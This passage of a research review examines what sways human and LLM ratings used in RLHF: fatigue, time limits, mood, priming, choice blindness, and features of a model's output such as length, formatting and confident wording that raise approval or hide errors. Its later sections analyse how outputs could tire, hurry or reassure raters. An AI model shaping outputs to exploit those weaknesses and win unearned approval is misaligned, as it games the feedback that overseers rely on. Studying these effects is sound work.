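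Kern and colleagues tested whether the order of the tasks affected people's ratings. They had 917 people judge up to 50 tweets each for hate speech and for offensive language. One group checked all its tweets for hate speech and then checked them again for offensive language. Another group did the reverse. People marked 59.0 percent of tweets as offensive when that question came first and 54.4 percent when it came second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5 and 31.8 percent.

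If tiredness caused the drop, it led people to let more text pass, which in a safety rating amounts to approval. Kern and colleagues mention fatigue as a possible reason why the second round of offensive-language labels was harder for models to predict. However, fifty tweets is a short task, and people who have just been looking for hate speech may reserve "offensive" for worse things than they otherwise would. A group that answered both questions on a single screen had the least clicking to do but flagged the fewest tweets, at 51.6 and 26.8 percent, so fewer flags are not a reliable sign of tiredness.

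The researchers also trained copies of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on each group's labels and tested them on labels from all the groups. For offensive language, models trained on labels from the two orders scored almost the same on this test, 79.7 and 79.4 percent, although the labels themselves differed by nearly five points.

Professional assessors are inconsistent too. *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements* (Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson, 2011) examined TREC, a long-running programme in which assessors judge whether documents are relevant to a search topic. The collections contain near-identical documents, so assessors sometimes unknowingly judged the same text twice. Among pairs with at least one "relevant" verdict, 15 to 24 percent had conflicting verdicts, depending on the collection and the rating scale.

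Conflicting verdicts tended to be further apart in the queue than matching ones. In one collection, conflicting pairs were 133 documents apart on average, and matching pairs were 32 apart. Assessors were also more consistent when they had seen similar documents in between. This suggests that they forgot their criteria or slowly changed them, which can happen to a well-rested person. They also tended to repeat the label they had just given. When Scholer and colleagues split the judgements into an early and a late half, the two halves produced different rankings of search engines, and in one year only three systems were in the top ten of both. Part of that difference probably comes from the documents, since assessors worked through the older collections one news source at a time.

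### Time limits

*Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) reported that limiting people's time improved their judgements. Online workers graded how relevant news articles were to a search topic, and the researchers compared these grades with earlier ones from trained judges. Quality was highest when workers had 25 to 30 seconds per article.

Details in Maddalena's thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, make this less surprising. With no time limit, the median judgement took 13 seconds. When workers had up to 15 or 30 seconds but could answer sooner, their agreement with the trained judges (kappa) was 0.47 to 0.50, the same as with no limit. Keeping the article on screen for exactly 30 seconds, with no option to move on sooner, produced the clearest gain. Kappa rose from 0.50 to 0.61 for American workers and from 0.47 to 0.50 for Indian workers. Most workers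 would have chosen to spend less than 30 seconds, so the fixed time slowed them down. This supports the idea that haste harms judgement but offers little support for deadlines.

Very short time limits reduced agreement. When the article disappeared after 3 seconds, kappa was 0.39 for American workers and 0.35 for Indian workers, compared with 0.52 and 0.43 at 15 seconds. Agreement was also lower on two technical topics, eye damage from ultraviolet light and carbon monoxide poisoning.

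Another experiment helps show whether extra raters can make up for hurried ones. The researchers gave each article a budget of 150 seconds of attention and divided it in different ways. Among American workers, the majority verdict had a kappa of 0.54 with 25 workers spending 6 seconds each and 0.61 with five workers spending 30 seconds each. For Indian workers, the figures were 0.38 and 0.50. The scores vary somewhat unevenly across time limits, but the overall pattern is consistent with hurried people making the same mistakes, because a majority vote removes only the mistakes that people don't share.

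*The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018), a University of Waterloo study, is the most useful one for the question of approval because it counted the two kinds of mistake separately. In the study, 48 people each judged 120 news articles, half of them relevant to the topic. The text disappeared after 15, 30 or 60 seconds, depending on the set, though people could still answer afterwards. Half the sets showed full articles and half showed short excerpts. The table combines the results for both.

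| Time limit | Average time taken | Accuracy | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 9.0 seconds | 70% | 68% | 30% |
| 30 seconds | 12.3 seconds | 70% | 64% | 26% |
| 60 seconds | 17.0 seconds | 72% | 64% | 23% |

Accuracy hardly moved, and the small difference could easily be chance. A later paper on the same six conditions with 60 participants, *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019), also concluded that a 15-second limit speeds up judging without significantly affecting its quality. But the mistakes changed in kind. Under the shortest limit, people wrongly accepted 30 percent of the irrelevant articles instead of 23 percent, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for that. They also accepted slightly more of the relevant ones, which is why overall accuracy hid the shift. (The thesis describes people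 as more "liberal" when they had more time, but its own error rates show the opposite.)

One possible reason is that noticing a missing or wrong detail takes longer than recognising an article's subject. One topic was human smuggling, and under the instructions only incidents involving at least ten people counted. A hurried reader may accept an article because it is about smuggling, without looking for the number as a reader with more time would. In the same way, a hurried rater could see that an answer is about lisinopril and miss one wrong figure in it.

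The time pressure in this experiment was mild, since the text disappeared before people had decided in only about 18 percent of the 15-second cases. A shorter limit might increase false acceptances, or it might just make people guess.

### Ratings of language models

None of the people in these experiments was rating a chatbot. A search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that varied the time limit or session length while people compared model outputs. Wen and colleagues limited evaluators' time in an experiment described later, but they were testing the effects of training, not of the time limit.

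Some recent papers touch on the subject while studying something else. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people rated responses as either text or audio. The audio sessions averaged 47 minutes and the text sessions 27, yet both groups found the work about equally difficult and failed attention checks at similar rates. The extra 20 minutes apparently did not exhaust the audio group, but listening and reading differ enough to make this weak evidence about session length. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) tracked the quality of 15 annotators' work over long sessions, but it compared label formats and did not vary session length.

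*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) asked people to rate pairs of stories, each about 500 words long, on six qualities. To check for fatigue, the researchers plotted how long each person took over successive pairs. One annotator, whom they describe as a professional, worked unusually fast, and removing that person's ratings changed the overall results by 0.2 to 1.9 points. This suggests that one fast reader had little effect on the results, but it doesn't show what would happen if every annotator had to work at that pace.

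People's preferences between model outputs also change when there is no deadline. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same response 68 percent of the time. If all the comparisons were equally difficult, people who choose their usual favourite 80 percent of the time would repeat their choices at this rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This much ordinary variation would make a modest effect of tiredness hard to detect in a study of this size.

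### What could explain the disagreement

The findings probably conflict partly because the tasks differed. Deciding whether a picture shows a zebra with stripes takes a few seconds and has a right answer. The Setswana annotators mostly disagreed over whether a tweet was negative or neutral, which often depends on irony. TREC assessors contradicted themselves mainly over partially relevant documents. Kern and colleagues note that the wording and order of survey questions affect answers about opinions more than answers about facts. Rating chatbot answers involves both opinions and facts, and some of the facts are slow to check. Judging an answer's tone is more like labelling the tweets, while checking a drug dose is more like judging the technical search topics, on which hurried workers did badly.

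Freedom to stop also matters. The image workers could leave at any moment, and those who stayed may have been the ones the work suited, whereas the students had a fixed amount to finish alongside their exams. Hata and colleagues cite US Air Force research in which airmen's thinking deteriorated over long compulsory shifts, and another study in which people misjudged how much rest they needed. A contractor with three minutes per answer and a system that flags slow work has less freedom than the image workers had, so the image workers' steady accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy under a quota.

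The studies also differed in whether they measured accuracy, agreement between people, or people's agreement with their own earlier verdicts. Each of these can change while the others stay the same, and none directly shows whether a model would benefit. Random mistakes only weaken the signal, so a model gains from tiring or hurrying people only if their mistakes tend to favour approval.

Only two of the results here have a clear direction of that sort: the extra false acceptances under Rahbariasl's 15-second limit and the missing flags in the second round of Kern and colleagues' experiment. Only the first comes from an experiment that changed the time available. By the arithmetic for absolute ratings, approval of a model that is wrong 30 percent of the time would rise by about 2 points if false approvals rose from 23 to 30 percent. In the invented example of tired raters, false approvals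 rose by 40 points, far more than in the Waterloo experiment.

Comparisons would reduce the effect further. Rahbariasl separated people's readiness to say "relevant" from their ability to tell relevant and irrelevant articles apart. The standard measure of that ability, d′, was 1.29 with a 60-second limit and 1.12 with a 15-second limit, a difference that could be chance. If people had instead seen one relevant and one irrelevant article side by side, the usual formula predicts that they would have picked the relevant one

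Φ(d′ / √2)

of the time, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 82 percent with the longer limit and 79 percent with the shorter one. A general readiness to say yes cancels out here, as a good mood does. Hurry could still favour a wrong answer that was longer or more polished than the right one, but none of these experiments tested that.

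## Do mood, expectations and presentation change the ratings?

Even a rested rater with plenty of time can score the same output differently on two occasions, because their mood, the items they saw before it, or the way the screen presents the choice may have changed. The evidence for the effect of earlier items is fairly good, but the evidence on mood is mixed. The most striking results on presentation show that ratings are easy to shift, but those results have little to do with the rater's state. As in the research on tiredness, nearly all of these conditions came from experimenters or daily life, so the findings don't show how a model's output affects a rater.

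### Preferences that people construct when asked

RLHF treats a rating as a measurement of a preference the rater already had. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this is often wrong, drawing on sixty years of research into how people answer questions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people's answers to the same question months apart were almost unrelated. Many of them apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

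Other answers draw on real considerations, but people form them only when asked. Psychologists call these constructed preferences. People who choose A over B may still rate B higher when they score both on a numerical scale. They also respond differently to a 90 percent survival rate and a 10 percent mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. One explanation is that people hold many considerations at once and answer from whichever are on their minds. For example, a rater who values both warmth and brevity might give brevity more weight after a morning of reading long-winded answers.

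Ghafouri and colleagues found likely examples of both in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Such a reply contains hardly anything to have a preference about. Another annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Neutrality can seem balanced or evasive, so the score may have depended on which thought came first.

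Ghafouri and colleagues, who propose repeating and rewording items as a check on ratings, examined 44 repeated judgements that differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because they selected these cases for inconsistency, the counts don't show how common either kind is among all ratings. The classification also relies on what the text was about, but a greeting's score, for example, could have depended on other answers the person had just read.

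Non-attitudes produce random scores, as with greetings, and these only weaken the training signal. Constructed preferences can skew ratings in a consistent direction if something in the setting keeps bringing the same consideration to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, so the setting should matter most for close comparisons and contested values.

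### Mood as a source of information

According to the theory of mood as information, people judge something partly by asking themselves how they feel about it, so they can mistake a mood that came from somewhere else for a reaction to it. The theory predicts that the mistake disappears once they recognise where the mood came from.

The classic evidence is Schwarz and Clore's *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). In one experiment, 61 undergraduates described a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail and then judged how satisfied they were with their lives. In the other, an interviewer phoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days. The interviewer either didn't mention the weather, mentioned it in passing, or described it as a subject of the study. People reported more satisfaction on sunny days, but only when the interviewer hadn't drawn their attention to the weather.

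The weather result has not held up. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, points out that the reported difference, 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, was larger than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse. The 84 people were also spread over six combinations of weather and wording, with about 14 in each. A later analysis matched weather records to 90,000 answers from an Australian survey and found essentially no effect. Another, with a million Americans, also found none, even on days unusually sunny or cloudy for the season.

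As Simonsohn notes, these failures do not refute the theory. Weather has only a tiny effect on mood, and the large surveys did not measure mood. Even if mood does affect judgement, the weather may not have changed people's moods enough for the effect to show.

Experiments that change mood more directly have given mixed results. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* (2021) reports that researchers put most participants in a good or bad mood and then asked about their work, health and personality. The answers changed little or not at all, and a second experiment gave the same result. A few items, including job satisfaction, showed hints of an effect, but the researchers ran so many tests that some would have looked positive by chance. Reporting job satisfaction means making an evaluation, so it is closer to rating an answer than reporting workload is.

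By contrast, *Mood-congruent judgment is a general effect* reports three studies, with 202, 1,065 and 524 participants, in which people's judgements matched their mood. People in a good mood, for instance, thought good weather was more likely. But the studies did not manipulate mood, so a cheerful temperament could explain both the good mood and the optimism.

Mood can also push a judgement in the opposite direction. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of this research, describes an experiment in which people liked funny film clips better after an upsetting film than after a pleasant one. In another, people who had spent time in a pleasant room said they were more satisfied with life in general but less satisfied with their housing. The room apparently improved their mood but also gave them something better to compare their housing with. A delightful answer could likewise make the next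 one seem better or duller, and it is hard to predict which.

Crowd workers have described such effects themselves. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, interviewed nine people about labelling hateful tweets. One said that, depending on the day, he might think "I hate how sensitive the whole world is today" and mark a tweet as acceptable. Another had to leave the computer every half hour during such tasks because the material was exhausting, which suggests that items can also affect a rater's state.

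However, all nine worked mainly for the money, and most put the instructions ahead of their own views because a client could refuse to pay. Clear guidelines may therefore limit how much mood affects a paid annotator's labels, but a user tapping a thumbs-up button has no such guidelines. One man's account also can't show how large the effect is, or whether mood would shift other workers' labels in the same direction.

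None of this research put people in a good or bad mood and then had them rate a language model's outputs. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025), a thesis on a related subject, describes a system that assigns labelling tasks according to annotators' past accuracy, mood and tiredness, and reports that it reduced errors. But the annotators were simulated, with the effects of mood and tiredness built in, so the work showed that such a system could help if those effects exist but did not test whether they do.

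If the theory is right, mood affects a rating most when the rater doesn't notice where the mood came from. A good lunch or a charming earlier answer could raise the score of a dull answer. If the rater were comparing two answers and mood raised both scores equally, the comparison wouldn't change.

### Expectations set by earlier items

The quality of the first items an assessor sees can change the standard they apply to later ones, an effect researchers call threshold priming. Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, had 82 people at a university judge documents for three search topics. Participants saw one document at a time and could not change earlier answers. The first 20 or so documents, roughly two fifths of the total, were highly relevant for one group, moderately relevant for another and irrelevant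 for a third. Everyone then judged the same mixed set.

People who started with irrelevant documents gave the later ones higher scores on average than the other groups did. Their scores were also further from the expert assessors' scores, and they tended to overrate documents of low relevance. Since everyone finished with the same documents, the difference must come from what they had seen before or from chance differences between the groups. With about 27 people in each group, the estimate of the effect's size is rough. Scholer and colleagues found that people recalibrated once they saw documents of varying relevance, so the effect probably fades.

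A single earlier item can affect ratings differently from a long run of items. In *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015) hired 220 professional assessors to judge web pages for 400 Bing queries. Some judged a page on its own, while others first judged a different page for the same query. Assessors who had labelled the first page "Good" or "Perfect" tended to give the next page the same label, but those who had chosen "Bad" were less likely to choose it again.

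The effect was by far the clearest after "Good". For the other two labels, the published p-values are smaller than the test described in the paper would give. Recalculating them gives about 0.012 after "Bad" and 0.034 after "Perfect", which is weaker evidence but still below the usual threshold of 0.05. Some of the repetition may reflect personal habit, because an assessor who favors "Good" will tend to give it to both pages.

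Shokouhi and colleagues think their result is compatible with threshold priming. One page is unlikely to change an assessor's standard for what counts as relevant, but it may lead them to expect a similar page next. A long run of pages changes the standard.

Shokouhi and colleagues also looked for a similar pattern in six weeks of Bing searches. They compared people who opened two results and either left each page within 15 seconds or stayed for at least 30. Of those who left the first page quickly, 44 percent also left the second quickly, compared with 18 percent of those who stayed on the first. Poor search results often come in batches, which explains some of this. But people also spent different amounts of time on the same page depending on whether they had opened another result first. This matters for products that treat users' behaviour as a kind of rating.

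Annotators sometimes notice that the texts they have just read affect their ratings. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators scored texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). One reported that, after several subjective texts in a row, they had begun to look for signs of objectivity and had probably scored the following texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. When two annotators rescored 250 texts four months later, their new scores correlated with their old ones at only 0.58 and 0.42. Annotators had disagreed about most of those texts the first time, so these correlations are probably lower than they would be for typical texts.

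Replacing people with LLM judges doesn't necessarily remove the problem. According to *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), language models judging documents in batches also score the same document differently depending on which documents open the batch.

Suppose a rater has just judged twenty poor answers and now reads a mediocre one. Both findings predict a generous rating, because the poor answers have lowered the rater's standard and the last "Bad" label makes another one less likely. After twenty excellent answers, the two effects would conflict, because they would make the rater stricter but the last label would make another high label more likely.

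In absolute ratings, the lower standard would work like the mood bonus. If it added 0.5 to the mediocre answer's score of 0, the chance of a thumbs up would rise from 50 to 62 percent.

Lowering expectations on purpose would be a poor strategy. If the twenty poor answers have a score of −1, each gets a thumbs up 27 percent of the time instead of 50, and together they lose between four and five approvals. Each mediocre answer afterwards gains only 0.12 of an approval, so it would take 38 of them to make up the loss, and the rater's expectations would probably have adjusted by then. Training on single answers would also give the poor answers no credit for the later gains.

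The effect is more likely to distort comparisons between models. If raters give absolute ratings to a weak model one week and to its successor the next, they will rate the successor higher than they otherwise would, because they have become used to a low standard. But as models improve, raters accustomed to good answers may become stricter, so that approval rises more slowly than quality.

### Presentation and choice blindness

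Some changes in presentation make little difference. In *Hear Me Out*, Roy, Balayn and colleagues (2023) had 49 people judge the relevance of short passages, either as text or as speech, and found the two groups equally accurate overall. For passages longer than 120 words, however, listeners took about twice as long as readers and were less reliable.

Changing only the wording or display can shift annotators' preferences, although it should not, and designers can do this deliberately. In one of Ghafouri and colleagues' examples, an annotator gave harmfulness scores of 100 out of 100 and 0 to two requests that meant much the same thing, both asking for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

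People may also be unaware of what influenced them. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned its position as a reason.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters would notice if the screen showed a different choice from the one they had made. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a switch "choice blindness". In the original choice blindness experiments, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13 percent of the switches when they happened.

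Wu recruited 50 people online to compare pairs of AI responses. Each person judged 20 pairs and sometimes had to explain their choice on the next page, which showed only the response they had supposedly selected. In four trials, that page showed the response they had rejected. Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent. Thirty-nine people missed all four, although nine of them described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

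One participant had to choose between two explanations of why people call Lucifer the morning star, and preferred the one that discussed the planet Venus. The page then showed the other explanation, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Only 42 of the 200 explanations clearly drew on the swapped response. Another 69 described the response the person had really chosen, and 71 were too vague to connect with either. So in about a third of the trials, people didn't report the swap but still gave reasons for their original choice. Some of them may have skimmed the page, or noticed something odd and said nothing.

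The responses were also hard to tell apart in quality, which makes a swap easier to miss. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, where chance would give 50. Wu gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 86 to 94 percent for missed swaps, but this treats the 200 trials as independent. Since all 18 detections came from 11 people, the uncertainty is probably larger.

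The experiment shows that a rater's later explanation is a poor check on whether the system recorded the right choice. It doesn't show that presentation changed the choice, because the swap happened after the participant chose. Wu also didn't vary anyone's mood, tiredness or expectations, so the result is evidence that ratings are fragile but not that a rater's state affects them.

### LLM judges under pressure

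In Wu's second experiment, fifteen LLM judges each compared 200 pairs of responses. After a model had chosen a response and explained why, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5 percent of trials and otherwise corrected it. The other six accepted it in 4 to 33 percent of trials.

Correcting the mistake was easy because the model's earlier answer was still in its context, the text it could refer to. When Wu had the models first give only a label, without reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six models remained almost perfect, so not all the judges relied on their earlier explanations.

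The models gave way much more readily to social pressure. In this condition, Wu correctly told the model which response it had chosen, but said the other was much better and asked it to reconsider. Among the thirteen models that ran this test correctly, the median model gave way 91.4 percent of the time. The group included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, so current judges may behave differently.

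An LLM judge does not get tired, but earlier text in its context can affect its ratings. Wu's experiment shows that a message can change the judge's verdict even when the responses under review stay the same. However, the pressure came from the experimenter after the verdict, not from a response the model was judging.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu then examined how wrong labels affect training by randomly reversing some of the labels in a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training comparisons of AI responses. Wu trained two reward models on the altered data and tested them on 8,552 other comparisons. The models had 86 million and 2 billion parameters, both small by current standards.

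| Labels reversed | Loss of accuracy in the smaller model |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

With 10 percent of the labels reversed, accuracy fell only slightly, but the reward model's preference differed from the one it had with clean labels on 11 percent of the test comparisons. Most of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure because some corrected wrong preferences. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank faster than accuracy fell. It halved when Wu reversed about 16 percent of the labels for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger.

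The arithmetic of random reversals explains much of this. If a share p of raters prefers answer A and a share s of the labels is reversed, the share of labels favouring A becomes

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

In the lisinopril example, 73 percent of raters prefer the correct answer. If 10 percent of labels are reversed, that answer wins 68 percent of comparisons, and the fitted gap falls from 1 to 0.77. If 30 percent are reversed, it wins 59 percent, and the gap falls to 0.37. The correct answer stays ahead until half the labels are reversed, so accuracy can remain high while the signal weakens.

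A change in rater state that favours one kind of answer can alter which answer wins more often, even when the same number of random errors would not. Suppose that in 10 percent of comparisons, haste or mood makes the rater choose the longer answer whatever its merits. A shorter answer that would otherwise win 54 percent of comparisons now wins 0.9 × 54, or 49 percent. If a random 10 percent of choices were reversed instead, it would still win 53 percent. Wu's figures for random errors therefore don't show that reward models can cope when 10 percent of labels come from raters whose state favours one kind of answer.

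Label errors can also do more damage when they fall on close comparisons. Wu reversed 30 percent of the labels in two other ways, choosing either the clearest comparisons or the closest. Reversing the closest changed the smaller model's preference on 40 percent of test comparisons, against 23 percent for the clearest. If raters' states mostly affect close calls, as the research on constructed preferences suggests, they could influence training more than the number of labels they change implies.

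To see how the errors affected the choice of outputs, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had the reward models pick the best. Wu judged the picks with a reward model trained on clean labels. When half the training labels were wrong, the corrupted model's picks from 64 responses were no better than random ones, yet its own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. Wu did not train a policy on these scores, so how much full RLHF would magnify the damage remains untested.

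Random labelling errors strengthened the link between a response's length and the score the reward models gave it. The correlation was 0.16 with clean labels, 0.22 with 10 percent of labels reversed, and 0.29 with 30 percent reversed. As the labels carried less information about quality, length accounted for more of the variation in scores. Raters could therefore help longer answers win even if their mistakes favour no particular kind of answer.

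## What in a model's output could tire, hurry, please or reassure a rater?

A model produces the text a rater has to read, though it can't set the rater's deadline. People tend to prefer outputs that are long, neatly formatted, confident or flattering, and in one experiment they flagged fewer factual errors in confident answers. These findings show that an output's style can affect its rating, but most of them don't show whether the style tired, hurried, pleased or reassured the rater.

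A feature such as warmth can raise a rating in two ways. Raters may count it in the answer's favour, because they like it or take it as a sign of quality. Or it may change how they judge, for instance by making them less critical. Suppose a rater approves a warm answer about lisinopril, then reads a plain answer about train times from a different model. The plain answer will get a more generous rating than usual if the warmth made the rater less critical, but not if the rater only counted it in the first answer's favour. The warm answer's own rating would be higher either way, so it can't show which effect occurred.

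Developers could therefore test whether a warm answer changes the rater by having the rater score a later, unrelated item. An unchanged rating wouldn't rule out a change in the rater, because the effect may fade before the next item. A higher rating is better evidence, as long as the comparison group first read an equally good answer without the warmth. Otherwise the first answer's quality could have shifted the rater's standards, as in threshold priming.

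### Length and the cost of checking

Roy and colleagues cite a finding that people took about 10 seconds to judge a 100-word document and about 25 seconds for one of 1,000 words. Roy and colleagues credit it to the overview of a 2012 crowdsourcing project at TREC, but the figures also match a formula from Smucker and Clarke (2012), in *Time-based calibration of effectiveness measures*. According to *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), they estimated it from a user study:

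time in seconds = 0.018 × number of words + 7.8

Deciding whether a document is relevant takes 7.8 seconds, and reading adds 0.018 seconds per word. A 100-word document therefore takes 9.6 seconds and a 1,000-word document takes 25.8. That reading rate is more than 3,000 words a minute, over ten times an ordinary reading speed, so people must have been skimming or stopping early.

Someone who rated chatbot answers this way would spend little extra time on long ones. The 700-word answer about lisinopril would take about 20 seconds and a 100-word answer about 10, so a three-minute limit would hardly matter.

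Looking for particular details takes much longer. In *Optimising Human-Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents* (2023), annotators extracted facts from judges' sentencing remarks, and their time rose roughly in proportion to the number of words. A semi-automated tool cut the average to 102 seconds regardless of length, about ten times faster than working by hand on documents of 4,000 words or more. That implies very roughly 1,000 seconds to extract facts by hand from 4,000 words, or a quarter of a second per word. At this pace, the lisinopril answer would take 175 of the contractor's 180 seconds. Longer answers therefore add far more time to a careful rater's work than to a careless rater's.

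Long sources can add to the time a rater spends checking an answer. *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025) compared workers who judged statements using full-length evidence with workers who used summaries. The workers with summaries were faster on average at every position in the sequence of statements except the second. An answer that cites several long documents would similarly take longer to verify than one that quotes the relevant sentence. Difficult prose may also slow readers, and researchers have found that RLHF can make programs less readable.

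However, Roy and colleagues also cite two studies that found no significant correlation between length and time. People may stop reading once they have made up their minds.

A longer text does not always make judgement worse. In a 1967 study that Roy and colleagues describe, people judged abstracts more accurately as the length rose from 30 words to 60 and then 300. A very short text may leave out what the rater needs. In a 1996 study, assessors were more likely to judge a document relevant if it was long. Hurried reading could contribute to this, but a long document also has more room for something relevant.

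A long answer uses up checking time whether or not the rater likes long answers. It can also leave less time for later answers, depending on how the employer sets the limit. If the rater has three minutes for each answer, the next one still gets its full three minutes. But if the rater has to finish twenty answers an hour, an extra minute on one leaves a minute less for the others, which could cause mistakes on a later answer even if the rater isn't tired.

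### Length and formatting that people prefer

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examined which features were more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. One dataset contained almost 50,000 choices by users of Chatbot Arena, who compare answers from two models. Another, from the AlpacaEval benchmark, contained about 170,000 choices by GPT-4.

| Feature | Preferred by people | Rejected by people | Preferred by GPT-4 | Rejected by GPT-4 |
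|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 192 words | 160 words | 325 words | 239 words |
| Bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Lists | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| Affirmative tone | 7.3% | 6.5% | 10.1% | 9.1% |

The answers people preferred were a fifth longer than the ones they rejected and more likely to contain bold text or a list. But the answers in each pair also differed in content. Better models may write longer answers with more lists, so people could have been choosing the better content.

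Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of formatting by taking answers with a given feature and making copies without it, producing 200 pairs per feature. A judge with no formatting bias would choose each version about half the time. Counting ties as half a win, GPT-4 Turbo favoured the version with bold text 89.5 percent of the time and the one with a list about 76 percent. Only models judged these pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether people share this bias.

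Even if people had judged them, the results wouldn't show why formatting helped. A rater might like bold text for its own sake, or the bold phrases might draw attention away from a mistake in the plain text, and either would raise the win rate.

A general lift in mood can't explain why the answer with the list won more often in the Arena data, because it would affect both answers equally. Users must have treated the two answers differently, perhaps because they liked lists or found them easier to read, or because lists tended to appear in better answers.

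*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that human quality scores rose with length until repetition became a problem. It also describes a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39 percent of the time, although 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The researchers in that study attributed the preference to a wordy, chatty style.

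A reward model can pick up a formatting preference from very little data. Zhang and colleagues first removed every example containing the feature they were testing from a set of comparisons. A reward model trained on the rest chose the version with a list 51 percent of the time. When they added comparisons that always favoured lists, equal to 0.7 percent of the data, the figure rose to 77.5 percent. Adding the same proportion of comparisons favouring bold text raised the figure for bold from 57.5 to 88 percent. Ordinary ratings would probably have a weaker effect, because people sometimes reject lists, whereas nothing in this data contradicted the added examples. This result concerns the step from ratings to the trained model, and it would hold whether raters liked the formatting or judged less carefully because of it.

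### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues tested directly whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people find in it. They gave five language models hidden instructions to write in a cautious or an assertive style, or in simple or complex language, and also collected answers with no style instruction. The 1,500 answers were summaries of news articles, product descriptions and replies to how-to questions.

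One group of online annotators marked errors in the answers, and another scored their overall quality. The researchers told the error checkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google and paid them 60 pence for each pair of answers. Median pay was over £13 an hour, which suggests that a typical pair took less than three minutes. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

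| Style | Answers in which annotators marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one | Minimum share of wrong answers that annotators passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The last column estimates the false approval rate, which roughly doubles between the cautious and the assertive style. It is calculated from the other two columns, assuming that every answer the annotators marked wrong really was wrong and that the researchers' sample was typical. If some of those answers were actually right, annotators missed even more errors.

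Raters judged 97.8 percent of the assertive answers factually correct and 92.9 percent of the cautious ones, although the researchers found errors in twice as many assertive answers as cautious ones. This advantage wouldn't cancel out when a rater compares an assertive answer with a cautious one, as the effect of a good mood would.

The exact figures are uncertain. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the gap between 12.5 and 24.6 percent could be chance, and they acknowledge that they weren't strictly unbiased judges. Even if errors were equally common in both styles, annotators marked them three times as often in cautious answers. In an earlier, similar experiment, Hosking and colleagues combined several people's verdicts by taking the most common one. If they did so here too, errors that only one person noticed would not be counted, which would lower the annotators'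 figures for every style and might exaggerate the differences between styles.

Models told to be cautious refused 24 percent of requests, compared with 3.5 percent normally, in addition to changing their tone. The figures in the table exclude those refusals. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. That may explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but it doesn't explain why annotators marked more.

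Complex language didn't hide factual errors the way sounding sure did. Annotators marked factual errors in 5.1 percent of the simply worded answers and 4.4 percent of the complex ones, but the difference wasn't significant. The researchers found errors in 25 percent and 18.6 percent, respectively.

Annotators may have treated confidence as evidence that an answer was true, which is often reasonable with a human expert and would not affect how they judged the next answer. Or the confident tone may have made them check less. The error counts fit both explanations, because an annotator could leave a wrong dose unmarked either by never looking it up or by looking it up and giving the answer the benefit of the doubt.

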